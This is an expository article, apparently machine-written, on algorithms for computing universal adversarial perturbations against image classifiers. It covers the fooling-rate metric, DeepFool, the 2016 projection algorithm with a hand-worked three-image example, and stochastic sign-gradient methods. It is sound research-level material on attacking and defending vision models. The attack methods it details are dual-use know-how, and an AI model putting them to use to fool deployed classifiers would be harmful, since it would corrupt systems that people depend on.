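# Iterative optimization methods for computing universal adversarial perturbations

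## What a universal perturbation is and how its strength is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes that alters an image classifier's answer on most images it is added to. People usually don't notice the change. Researchers first reported such patterns in 2016, in the leading image-recognition networks of the time, and have since developed several iterative algorithms for computing them. These algorithms differ in speed, in the number of example images they need and in how well their results transfer to other networks. Comparing them requires an agreed definition of "small" and an agreed measure of success.

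A classifier receives an image as a vector x of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has three brightness values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, so x is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier is a function k that takes x and returns a label k(x). A neural network computes a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. This splits the space of images into regions of constant label. The decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and their labels tie for the highest score. A perturbation is a vector v with the same number of entries as x. Adding it moves the image from x to x + v, and the label changes if x + v lies in a region with a different label.

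Work on such attacks began with perturbations made for one image at a time. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the shortest vector that changes the label of a given image. For two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the vectors it found had an average length of 0.27% of the image vector's length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. Because each vector is computed for a single image, an attacker who wants to alter another photograph has to solve a new optimization problem with full knowledge of the network. A universal perturbation is computed once, in advance, and attacking a new image then only requires adding the perturbation to it.

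It is not obvious that such a vector should exist, because the boundary near a photograph of a whale may not face the same way as the boundary near a photograph of a teapot. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that the shortest way to change an image's label is perpendicular to the nearest piece of decision boundary. A vector that works for both images has to be a compromise, so it is larger than the smallest one that would work for either image alone. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that universal perturbations for ImageNet usually change pixels by up to 10 units on the 0 to 255 scale, while 2 units are often enough to do considerable damage when each image gets its own perturbation.

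The formal definition comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Let μ be the distribution from which natural images come. A vector v is a universal perturbation for the classifier k if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

The norm condition caps the size of v at a budget ξ. The label condition requires that v change the label of a random image with probability at least 1 − δ, so that δ = 0.2 asks for a change on at least 80% of images. The experimenter chooses both numbers. Any vector that meets the two conditions qualifies, whether or not a smaller one exists, and a network usually has many of them. The true label of x appears nowhere in the definition, which matters below. (Most later papers write δ for the perturbation itself and ε for the budget.)

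### Norms, budgets and projection

The symbol ‖v‖ₚ stands for a norm, which assigns a size to the vector v. Work on universal perturbations uses two norms. The 2-norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The largest-pixel norm, written with p = ∞, is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, so a budget of 10 allows every colour value of every pixel to change by up to 10 units.

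Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the budgets at 2000 for the 2-norm and 10 for the largest-pixel norm. An average ImageNet validation image has a 2-norm of about 50,000 and a largest pixel value of about 250, so each budget is about 4% of the image's corresponding norm. This 4% is 15 to 20 times the relative length of the average single-image perturbation for CaffeNet or GoogLeNet, but the perturbation is still hard to see. The budget of 10 has become the convention. Papers that scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write it as 10/255, which Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) describe as a popular choice in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*.

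The 2-norm budget of 2000 and the ∞-norm budget of 10 limit perturbations differently. A perturbation with a 2-norm of 2000 spread evenly over 150,528 coordinates changes each one by about 5 units. Changing every coordinate by 10 units, as the ∞-norm budget allows, gives a 2-norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the 2-norm budget. However, the 2-norm budget allows a perturbation to change a few pixels by far more than 10 units. A fooling rate is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and budget used.

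Iterative algorithms build v up in steps, and the steps keep pushing it over the budget. The remedy is projection: replace v by the nearest vector that respects the budget, where "nearest" means smallest 2-norm distance whichever norm defines the budget. Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, give the formulas for a budget of 1, and scaling them to a budget ξ is straightforward:

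- For the 2-norm, leave v alone if its length is at most ξ. Otherwise multiply it by ξ/‖v‖₂, which shortens it to length ξ.
- For the largest-pixel norm, cut each coordinate off at ξ or −ξ and leave the coordinates in between as they are.

If v = (14, −3, 8) and the budget is 10, projection under the largest-pixel norm gives (10, −3, 8). This changes the direction of v because it shrinks only the coordinates that exceed the budget. Under the 2-norm, v has length 16.4, and projection rescales the whole vector to roughly (8.5, −1.8, 4.9), which keeps its direction. Both projections take time proportional to the number of coordinates, far less than a pass through a neural network. For finite values of p other than 1 and 2, Combettes and Pokutta knew of no dedicated projection method, so they proposed an iterative one.

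Once a coordinate has been cut off at the limit, further steps in the same direction don't change it. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that their perturbations reached this state quickly, so they halved the whole vector whenever the share of pixels at the limit stopped growing. This kept the pattern the optimization had found and let later steps change those coordinates again.

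### Fooling rate and accuracy

The usual measure of strength is the fooling rate, also called the fooling ratio, which is the share of test images whose predicted label changes when v is added. For m images x₁, …, xₘ, it is the number of images with k(xᵢ + v) ≠ k(xᵢ), divided by m. This estimates the probability in the label condition and, like that condition, counts any change in the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

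It is easy to mistake this for the loss of accuracy, meaning the fall in the share of images that the network labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation has the following effect:

| Label before | Label after | Images | Counts as fooled | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | same | 20 | no | 0 |
| correct | wrong | 50 | yes | −50 |
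| wrong | correct | 5 | yes | +5 |
| wrong | another wrong label | 10 | yes | 0 |
| wrong | same | 15 | no | 0 |

The fooling rate is 65%, but accuracy falls by 45 points, from 70% to 25%. Subtracting the fooling rate from 100% gives 35%, which is not the remaining accuracy because 15 images were wrong from the start and stayed wrong. Converting one measure into the other requires a breakdown like the one in the table.

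Shafahi and colleagues objected to the fooling rate because it can go up when the perturbation turns a misclassified image into a correctly classified one, as with the five images in the third row. For that reason, they called the measure uncommon and reported accuracy on perturbed images.

The fooling rate counts every changed label, so it can include misclassified images that the perturbation corrects, but this is probably rare on ImageNet. A changed label can become any of 999 others, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels, so few misclassified images should get the correct label by chance. Images that change from one wrong label to another matter more. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool paper reports that CaffeNet misclassifies 42.6% of unperturbed validation images. When a universal perturbation reaches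 a fooling rate of 93.3% on that network, at least 35.9 of those 93.3 percentage points must come from images that were already misclassified.

Mopuri and colleagues defend the fooling rate, arguing that it should capture how much the perturbation changes the network's output, whether or not that output was correct. A poor classifier whose predictions rarely change under attack then gets a low fooling rate, which correctly marks it as robust. The fooling rate also needs no true labels, so anyone can compute it on unlabelled photographs. Zhang, Benz and colleagues called it the most widely adopted metric in 2021, and most of the literature on universal perturbations still reports it. The accuracy figure is more useful for judging how much damage an attack does to a working system.

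Another criticism is that the measure ignores what the new label is. A change from one breed of terrier to another counts as much as a change from terrier to bus. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) discusses this problem. Attacks that aim at one chosen label avoid it because they have their own measure, which Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) define in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* as the share of images that end up with the chosen label, excluding images that already belonged to that class.

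Terms also vary between papers. In *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against target recognition in radar images, "fooling rate" covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), on single-image attacks, applies the same restriction to what it calls "attack success rate". In the example above, this rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%. The same perturbation thus scores 65%, 45 points or 71%, depending on the definition.

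### The standard test

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also established the usual test procedure. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, on average ten per class, and measured its fooling rate on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Testing on separate images shows whether a perturbation merely fits its generating images, the ones used to compute it. With 10,000 generating images, the fooling rates on the two sets differed by at most 2.4 percentage points across six networks and both norms, so there was little overfitting. The gap becomes a concern when there are few generating images.

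*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still uses this protocol, with ten training images from each class, a budget of 10/255 and the 50,000 validation images for testing. It also adds a harder setting with only 500 generating images, fewer than one per class. Other work uses different settings. Shafahi and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 generating images on ImageNet, so two published rates may differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithms.

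A fooling rate also depends on which network classifies the images. The simplest test uses the source network, whose gradients were used to compute v. This is often called the white-box setting because the attacker can see inside the network. Transfer is the fooling rate of the same v on another network. Weng and colleagues use one formula for both measures, replacing the source network f with the other network f′ throughout, so a transfer test compares the predictions of f′ on the perturbed and clean images. Transfer rates are usually lower, but they are the relevant measure for an attacker who cannot inspect the target network.

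Transfer tests on ImageNet still give the attacker an advantage. The networks differ in architecture, but they all learned from the same training set, and the images used to compute the perturbation usually come from it too. Mopuri and colleagues called the 2016 transfer experiments "semi white-box" because a real attacker might have access to neither the network nor the data.

### What a random vector does

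Any disturbance will change some labels, because some images lie close to a decision boundary, so a fooling rate needs a baseline. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added random vectors of 2-norm 2000 to the validation images. On CaffeNet these vectors changed the labels of about 10% of the images, against 85% for a universal perturbation of the same length. For the largest-pixel norm, Mopuri and colleagues drew every coordinate at random between −10 and 10 and measured fooling rates from 8.4% on VGG-19 to 12.9% on CaffeNet, with four other networks in between. This second baseline is slightly weak, because such uniform noise has a typical 2-norm of about 2,240, well short of the 3,900 that the budget permits. A random pattern of +10s and −10s would probably give a somewhat higher fooling rate.

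The gap between 10% and 85% suggests that the decision boundaries near different images face in related directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random vector would need a 2-norm of about 20,000, ten times the budget, to change the label of most ImageNet images. If the boundaries faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about that long too. They computed the shortest label-changing vector for each of many validation images and found that these vectors cluster in a small part of the space. They then picked a random vector of 2-norm 2000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 directions that captured the most of this clustering. Without any search for a good direction within that subspace, this vector fooled nearly 38% of a fresh set of images, almost four times the rate of an unrestricted random vector.

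## The original algorithm: adding DeepFool steps and projecting

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the universal perturbations they reported in 2016 with DeepFool, their earlier method for finding a very small change that flips the label of one image. The universal algorithm goes through the images used to compute the perturbation one at a time. If the current perturbation does not yet fool an image, the algorithm runs DeepFool on that image, adds the resulting step to the perturbation, and projects the sum to keep it within the size limit. Gradient methods have since replaced this algorithm, largely because of weaknesses that appear even in a toy problem with three images and two pixels.

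### DeepFool: the smallest step for one image

The simplest case is a classifier with two labels and a linear score f(x) = wᵀx + b. Here w is a vector of weights, one for each pixel value, wᵀx is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. The classifier returns one label when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The vector w is perpendicular to that surface. The shortest path from x to the boundary therefore runs along w, and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. The step itself is

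r = −( f(x) / ‖w‖₂² ) w

For w = (3, 4), b = −10 and the two-pixel image x = (5, 5), the score is 15 + 20 − 10 = 25. Since w has length 5, the boundary is 25/5 = 5 units away. The step is −(25/25)(3, 4) = (−3, −4), which has length 5 and moves the image to (2, 1), where the score is 6 + 4 − 10 = 0.

A classifier with many labels has a score fₖ for each label k, and an image has one boundary with each rival of its current label c. If the scores are linear with weight vectors wₖ, the distance to the boundary with rival k is

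dₖ = |fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖wₖ − w_c‖₂

DeepFool computes this distance for every rival and picks the label l with the smallest one. The step is the same as before, with the difference between the two scores in place of f:

r = ( |f_l(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖w_l − w_c‖₂² ) (w_l − w_c)

The nearest boundary is not always that of the label with the second-highest score. Suppose one label trails the current one by 2 points and the difference between their weight vectors has length 1, while another trails by 3 points and the difference has length 3. The boundaries are 2 units and 1 unit away, so DeepFool steps toward the label that is 3 points behind, because its score closes the gap faster.

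For a linear classifier, this is the smallest step to the decision boundary. The scores of a deep network are not linear, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace each score with its linear approximation at the current point, using the gradient of fₖ in place of wₖ. They take the smallest step for this approximation, recompute the gradients at the new point and repeat until the label changes. With two labels, this is Newton's method for finding the zeros of a function. In their experiments, the label typically changed in fewer than three rounds.

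Newton's method can approach a boundary without crossing it. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel x, with score f(x) = x² − 2 and starting value x = 2. The first step moves x to 1.5 and the second to about 1.417, where the score is still positive at 0.007. Further steps bring x closer to √2 but never past it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total step by 1 + η, where η is a small overshoot, set to 0.02 in the 2015 experiments. This changes the total step from −0.583 to −0.595, which moves x to 1.405 and makes the score negative.

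DeepFool is greedy. Each round moves toward whichever boundary looks nearest at that point, so the final step isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible, but in tests it was shorter than those of the alternatives. The fast gradient sign method, for example, takes a single step that moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Even at the smallest size that fooled 90% of the images, these sign steps averaged 3.5% of the image's length on CaffeNet, about 13 times the DeepFool average. DeepFool was slower, taking 510 milliseconds per image on CaffeNet with the graphics card used in 2015, compared with 50 for a sign step.

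DeepFool can also minimize other norms. Under the largest-pixel norm, the smallest step changes every pixel by the same amount, |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example with w = (3, 4), that amount is 25/7, or about 3.57, compared with a largest change of 4 for the 2-norm step. The universal algorithm's inner problem minimizes the 2-norm even when the budget limits the largest pixel change, so its steps and its projection can use different norms.

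### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are the generating images x₁, …, xₘ, the classifier k, the norm p, the budget ξ and the tolerance δ, which sets the target fooling rate at 1 − δ.

1. Set v to zero.
2. Take the next image xᵢ and compare k(xᵢ + v) with k(xᵢ). If the labels differ, v already fools the image, so skip it.
3. Otherwise find Δvᵢ, the shortest r for which k(xᵢ + v + r) differs from k(xᵢ). DeepFool, started at xᵢ + v, supplies an approximation.
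4. Add the step and project: v ← P(v + Δvᵢ), where P returns the nearest vector within the budget.
5. After the last image, compute the fooling rate of v on all m images. If it has reached 1 − δ, return v. Otherwise go back to step 2 for another pass, starting from the current v.

The search in step 3 starts from the perturbed image rather than the clean one, so Δvᵢ only has to cover the remaining distance to the decision boundary. Images on which v already fools the classifier add nothing to v, which leaves more of the allowed norm for the others.

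The algorithm looks for a perturbation within the budget that reaches the target fooling rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it does not look for the smallest one, and it doesn't shorten v once the target is met. Each step targets a single image, and the algorithm uses the overall fooling rate only once per pass, to decide whether to stop. Their description of it as choosing a direction that maximizes the overall fooling rate is therefore only loosely true.

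On ImageNet, v reaches the budget early in the first pass. For CaffeNet, an average DeepFool step from a clean image has a 2-norm of about 135, which is 0.27% of a typical image's norm of 50,000. Fifteen such steps in one direction would reach the 2-norm budget of 2000. If the steps were all perpendicular, it would take about 220, still a small part of a pass over 10,000 images. These figures are rough, since later steps start from perturbed images, but they imply that v is at the limit for most of the run, so projection follows almost every addition.

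### A worked example with three images

A problem small enough to do by hand shows how the steps interact. The perturbation has two coordinates, v = (v₁, v₂), and the budget limits each to at most 0.8 in absolute value. There are three images:

- image A changes its label when v₁ ≥ 0.6;
- image B changes its label when v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1;
- image C changes its label when v₂ − v₁ ≥ 0.5.

All three boundaries are straight lines, so DeepFool's step is exact. The example counts reaching a boundary as crossing it, so it needs no overshoot. The step for A changes only v₁, the step for B raises v₁ and v₂ equally, and the step for C lowers v₁ and raises v₂ by the same amount. The algorithm takes the images in the order A, B, C.

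| Pass | Image | Step | v after adding | v after projection | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | A |
| 1 | B | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | A, B |
| 1 | C | (−0.55, 0.55) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) | B, C |
| 2 | A | (0.35, 0) | (0.6, 0.75) | (0.6, 0.75) | A, B |
| 2 | B | skipped | | (0.6, 0.75) | A, B |
| 2 | C | (−0.175, 0.175) | (0.425, 0.925) | (0.425, 0.8) | B |
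| 3 | A | (0.175, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | A, B |
| 3 | B | skipped | | (0.6, 0.8) | A, B |
| 3 | C | (−0.15, 0.15) | (0.45, 0.95) | (0.45, 0.8) | B |

In the fourth pass, A's step takes v back to (0.6, 0.8) and C's step returns it to (0.45, 0.8). Every later pass repeats this cycle and ends with a perturbation that fools only B.

No perturbation within the budget fools the classifier on all three images. When v₁ is at least 0.6, fooling it on C requires v₂ to be at least 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 0.8, so the best possible result is two out of three. The algorithm reached this result after the first pass and again halfway through each later pass, but lost it each time.

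With a target fooling rate of 60%, the algorithm stops after the first pass and returns (0.25, 0.75), which fools 67% of the images, but with a target of 80% it never stops. For a real network, the user doesn't know in advance whether any perturbation within the budget can reach the chosen target.

### Why the passes can stall

The step for one image can undo the step for another. In the first pass, C's step reduces v₁ from 0.8 to 0.25, and A returns to its original label. The algorithm doesn't check A again until the next pass. Later steps tend to undo earlier ones easily because DeepFool moves each image only just across the boundary. B keeps its new label after C's step in the first pass only because that step is exactly parallel to B's boundary.

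Projection can also cancel a step. In the third pass, C's step is just long enough to flip C, but the limit on v₂ removes its entire upward component. The remaining reduction of v₁ is too small to flip C but large enough that A is no longer fooled, so the step makes the perturbation worse for the set as a whole. The algorithm accepts it anyway because it never compares the fooling rate before and after a step.

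The overshoot is too small to help here. If every step is 2% longer, the perturbation settles at about (0.448, 0.8) over repeated passes and still fools only B.

Changing the order changes the result. Once v has reached the cycle, a pass that takes C before A ends at (0.6, 0.8) and fools A and B. In *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Kühne and Tödtli (2020) reproduce the 2016 algorithm and point out that rescaling v can undo successful perturbations of earlier images, and that the result depends on the order of the additions because v is projected between them. Their version shuffles the images after every pass. In the three-image example, shuffling would break the fixed cycle, but the result would then depend on whether A or C came last in the final pass.

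Shafahi and colleagues object that the outer loop, the repeated passes over the images, is not guaranteed to converge, and that the inner loop is slow because each pass runs DeepFool separately for every image that v does not fool. DeepFool took 510 milliseconds per image on CaffeNet with the 2015 hardware, so a first pass over 10,000 images would take up to 85 minutes. They replaced both loops with gradient steps on an average loss over batches of images.

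The algorithm can work in practice despite the missing guarantee. Kühne and Tödtli ran 20 passes with 10,000 images on each of five ImageNet networks, and by the end the fooling rate, averaged over the last five passes, typically varied by less than half a percentage point. A stable rate does not show that the algorithm has found the best perturbation, though. In the three-image example, the rate at the end of each pass is also stable, but it is only half of the highest possible rate.

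A smaller reproduction, Waris Radji's *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022), stalled at a fooling rate of 56%, below its target of 80%. It applied the algorithm to VGG-11, retrained to recognize 20 classes, with 1,000 generating images and a 2-norm budget of 2000. Radji attributes the shortfall to the small number of images, but the stopping test uses those same images, and a smaller set should be easier to fit. Conflicts between steps could explain the shortfall, as could the network, which had only 19 other labels for an image to move to. Having few images would better explain the lower rate, about 40%, on the whole validation set from which Radji drew them.

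### Iteration limits and overshoot in practice

The published algorithm has no limit on the number of passes, so working code has to add one. It also has to limit the number of DeepFool rounds per image and the number of rival labels DeepFool considers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released MATLAB and Python code with precomputed perturbations. Kühne and Tödtli took most of their settings from the original papers and this code, and used at most 10 DeepFool rounds and an overshoot of 0.02.

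The number of rival labels matters most for speed, because DeepFool needs a separate gradient for each one. Kühne and Tödtli found it infeasible to check all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Considering more labels usually raised the fooling rate.

Their results show that the algorithm is sensitive to details the 2016 paper does not specify, including the networks' trained weights and the number of passes used for each published figure. With the same perturbation budget and number of images, they fell 4 to 24 percentage points short of the published fooling rate on four networks and exceeded it by 3 points on the fifth. They suspected that differences in configuration caused the gaps, since their perturbations looked much like the originals.

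The projection may be another reason for the gap. The pseudocode that Kühne and Tödtli print rescales the whole vector instead of cutting off the coordinates that exceed the limit, which gives a different result under the largest-pixel norm. Rescaling turns the earlier example vector (14, −3, 8) into about (10, −2.1, 5.7) instead of (10, −3, 8). A single large coordinate then shrinks all the others, and the perturbation uses much less of its budget. If their code follows the printed formula, this could explain part of the gap, but not the better result on the fifth network.

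The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used Python library of attacks and defences, includes its own version of the algorithm. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), this version differs from the published one in three ways. It goes through the images in random order, stops after a maximum number of passes, and adds a step only if the inner attack changed the image's label. This check matters when DeepFool reaches its iteration limit before it reaches a boundary. It does not prevent the failure in the three-image example, because the toolbox checks the step before projecting it, and C's step succeeds at that point.

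The current documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists these default settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Attack used for each image | DeepFool |
| Maximum number of passes | 20 |
| Tolerance δ | 0.2, so the target is 80% |
| Budget | 10, under the largest-pixel norm |
| Maximum DeepFool rounds per image | 100 |
| Rival labels considered | the 10 most likely |
| DeepFool overshoot | 0.000001 |

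The DeepFool values are the defaults for running that attack alone, and a user can pass other values to the universal attack. The default overshoot is 20,000 times smaller than the 0.02 in the DeepFool paper. It leaves each image almost exactly on its boundary, where a slight change from a later step can return it to its old label. The documentation calls the budget a step size, but the algorithm uses it as the projection limit. If a network's pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 10 has no effect, so the user has to enter 10/255.

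A run that reaches the maximum number of passes returns its last perturbation, which may not be its best. In the three-image example with the order A, B, C, a cap of 20 passes yields (0.45, 0.8), which fools one image, although the first pass had found a perturbation that fools two. Keeping a copy of the best perturbation so far would avoid this with almost no extra computation, because the algorithm already computes the fooling rate after every pass. The toolbox reports the final fooling rate and whether the run converged, so a user can tell when a run has missed the target rate.

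### Different orders give different perturbations

Because the result depends on the order of the images, the algorithm can produce many perturbations for one network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it five times on GoogLeNet with the same images in different random orders. The normalized inner product of any two of the resulting perturbations, which is the cosine of the angle between them, was at most 0.1, so they were at least 84 degrees apart.

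The five images nevertheless had similar textures. This is possible because the inner product compares vectors pixel by pixel. A striped pattern and the same pattern moved sideways by a quarter of its period look identical to a viewer but have an inner product near zero. A value below 0.1 also doesn't mean that the perturbations are unrelated. Two random vectors in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.003, so a value near 0.1 would still be a noticeable overlap.

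This variety makes the attack harder to defend against by retraining. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F and trained it for five more rounds on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. When they ran the algorithm again on the retrained network, the fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure with ten fresh perturbations gave 80.0%, and more repetitions did not improve on 76.2%. In their 2017 poster, they attribute the limited improvement to the diversity of universal perturbations.

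### Adding up per-image perturbations is not enough

A much simpler method would be to run DeepFool once on each clean image, add up the resulting perturbations and scale the sum to the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal perturbation on CaffeNet with this sum and four other vectors: a random vector, a DeepFool perturbation for one image, a fast gradient sign perturbation for one image, and the average of the ImageNet images. They scaled each vector to the same 2-norm and measured its fooling rate on the validation images. According to their poster, the best of the five alternatives reached 45%, against 85% for the universal perturbation, so the sum reached at most 45%.

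The sum uses the same ingredients as the algorithm, so the difference must come from how the algorithm combines them. The sum includes a step for every image, even those that the other steps would have fooled anyway. Each step starts from the clean image, so it does not account for the other steps. The sum also makes only one pass, so it cannot return to images that are no longer fooled after later steps. The experiment did not test these differences separately, so it does not show how much each one contributes.

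In the three-image example, the steps from the clean images are (0.6, 0) for A, (0.5, 0.5) for B and (−0.25, 0.25) for C. They add up to (0.85, 0.75). Scaling this sum to the budget gives about (0.8, 0.71), which fools the classifier on A and B, so the naive sum does better here than the cycling algorithm. The algorithm's advantage on CaffeNet with thousands of images is therefore an empirical result and does not follow from the design of the method.

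Steps can still cancel each other. DeepFool picks the nearest boundary without regard to the accumulated perturbation v, so some of its steps shorten v. If v has length 10, a step of length 1 extends it to 11 when the two point the same way and shortens it to 9 when they point in opposite directions. *Fast-UAP* (2019) criticizes choosing the smallest step for this reason, and takes the direction of v into account when choosing each step. This made the computation faster and raised fooling rates by 9% on average, both on the source network and on others. Extra length cannot fully explain the higher rates, since projection removes anything beyond the budget. Part of the gain probably comes from steps that conflict less with those for earlier images.

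## Maximizing an average loss by stochastic gradient steps

Instead of correcting v for one image at a time, Shafahi and colleagues, in a paper they posted in 2018 and published in 2020, solve a single optimization problem over all N generating images:

maximize (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + v), subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

The function ℓ is the loss that training minimized by adjusting the network's weights. For a classifier this is usually cross-entropy, ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes v to increase the loss.

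The average loss replaces the fooling rate because the fooling rate has zero gradient almost everywhere. A tiny change in v usually changes no labels, but it can still change the loss, which starts to rise before an image's label changes. A higher average loss doesn't always mean that more images are fooled, because the loss also rises when the network becomes more wrong about images it already misclassifies.

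Shafahi and colleagues maximize the training loss, which depends on the correct labels. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the label that the network predicts for the clean image. This matches the definition of the fooling rate and needs no labelled images.

### One iteration of SPGD

Liu and colleagues call the method SPGD, for stochastic projected gradient descent, although it climbs the loss. It starts from v = 0, and each iteration has four steps:

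1. Draw a mini-batch B, a small random subset of the generating images.
2. Compute the gradient of each image's loss with respect to v and average the results: g = (1/|B|) Σ ∇ᵥ ℓ(x + v), summed over the images in B.
3. Take a sign step: v ← v + α sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Project v back to the budget, here under the largest-pixel norm.

Suppose three coordinates of v are (9.5, −3, 6), the corresponding entries of g are (0.002, −0.4, 0.01), α is 1 and the budget is 10. The sign step gives (10.5, −4, 7), and projection then gives (10, −4, 7). The second gradient entry is 200 times as large in magnitude as the first, but the sign step moves both coordinates by one unit.

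Liu and colleagues use a step of one unit on the 0 to 255 scale, batches of 250 and 20 passes over 10,000 images, which gives 40 steps per pass and 800 in total. A coordinate can move from zero to its limit in ten steps, so most of the run is spent determining which coordinates should be at +10 and which at −10.

An iteration takes little compute because the gradient with respect to v is the same as the gradient with respect to the image. One forward and one backward pass produce it, and a graphics card can process the whole batch at once. DeepFool computes a separate gradient for each rival label in each round, so a single image needs more than 20 backward passes if it considers ten rivals and takes two or three rounds. The images also have to be processed one at a time, since the step for each image starts from the v produced by the previous one. In Shafahi and colleagues' ImageNet runs,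 gradient steps were 13 times faster on average.

### What the convergence guarantee requires

Shafahi and colleagues list as an advantage that stochastic gradient methods come with convergence guarantees when the step size decreases. They cite Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*. The theorem there concerns minimizing a function F, which here is the negative of the average loss, and it has four main conditions:

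- The gradient of F can't change arbitrarily fast: the difference between the gradients at two points is at most a constant times the distance between the points.
- F stays above some fixed value in the region the algorithm visits.
- Averaged over the random choice of mini-batch, the step points downhill, with a length comparable to that of the true gradient. The variance of the steps has a limit.
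- The step sizes α₁, α₂, … have an infinite sum, but the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is an example.

Under these conditions, the expected size of the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero at some steps. The algorithm may still miss the best solution, since the gradient is also zero at a poor local optimum. With a fixed step size, the average squared gradient is guaranteed to fall only to a level proportional to the step size and the noise in the gradients.

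SPGD clearly meets only the second condition, because a continuous loss on a finite set of images is bounded when v stays within its budget. Its steps have a fixed size, so the sum of their squares is infinite. Most image networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs, which puts kinks in the loss where the gradient jumps. The theorem also covers a method without projection, whereas SPGD projects v back into the budget. When the best v lies at the edge of the budget, the gradient there usually points outward and isn't zero.

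The sign operation can also make the expected step point in the wrong direction. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give the one-dimensional example of minimizing x/4 for x between −1 and 1. Each stochastic gradient is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4, so its average is the true gradient, 1/4. Plain gradient steps therefore drift towards the minimum at −1. But the sign is +1 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4, so a sign step of size γ moves x up by γ/2 on average, away from the minimum.

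Suppose that, at one pixel, a quarter of the images have large gradients of one sign and the rest have small gradients of the opposite sign. Sign steps on single images then move the perturbation, on average, in the direction that raises the loss for most images, even if the average loss increases in the other direction. Averaging gradients over a larger batch before taking the sign reduces this discrepancy. The discrepancy might even help this attack, since the fooling rate counts fooled images regardless of the size of their gradients.

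Karimireddy and colleagues also show that sign descent can fail even with exact gradients and shrinking steps. Their second example minimizes ε|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with ε between 0 and 1. The second term outweighs the first, so every sign step from a point with x₁ + x₂ = 2 raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum stays at 2, and the algorithm never reaches the minimum at (0, 0).

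Sign methods converge under extra assumptions. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) reviews results that rely on very large batches, on symmetric noise with a single peak, or on momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps. It notes that many kinds of noise in practice aren't symmetric. For universal perturbations, *Off the Rails* (2026), which studies attacks on software that plans a car's path, states a convergence theorem for the optimizer Adam with projection. The theorem assumes that the gradients have bounded variance and uses a step size that shrinks over the run. These guarantees don't cover SPGD with fixed steps, so the evidence for it is experimental.

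### Why the loss needs a cap

The example with images A, B and C from the previous section, where each coordinate of v is limited to 0.8, shows how the choice of loss affects the result. Suppose each image's loss is its margin, the amount by which v exceeds the threshold at which the label changes. The losses are then v₁ − 0.6 for A, v₁ + v₂ − 1 for B and v₂ − v₁ − 0.5 for C.

The three margins sum to v₁ + 2v₂ − 2.1, whose gradient is (1, 2) everywhere. Every sign step raises both coordinates, and the ascent ends at (0.8, 0.8), which fools A and B. This is the best possible result. The DeepFool-based algorithm also reached it but kept losing it.

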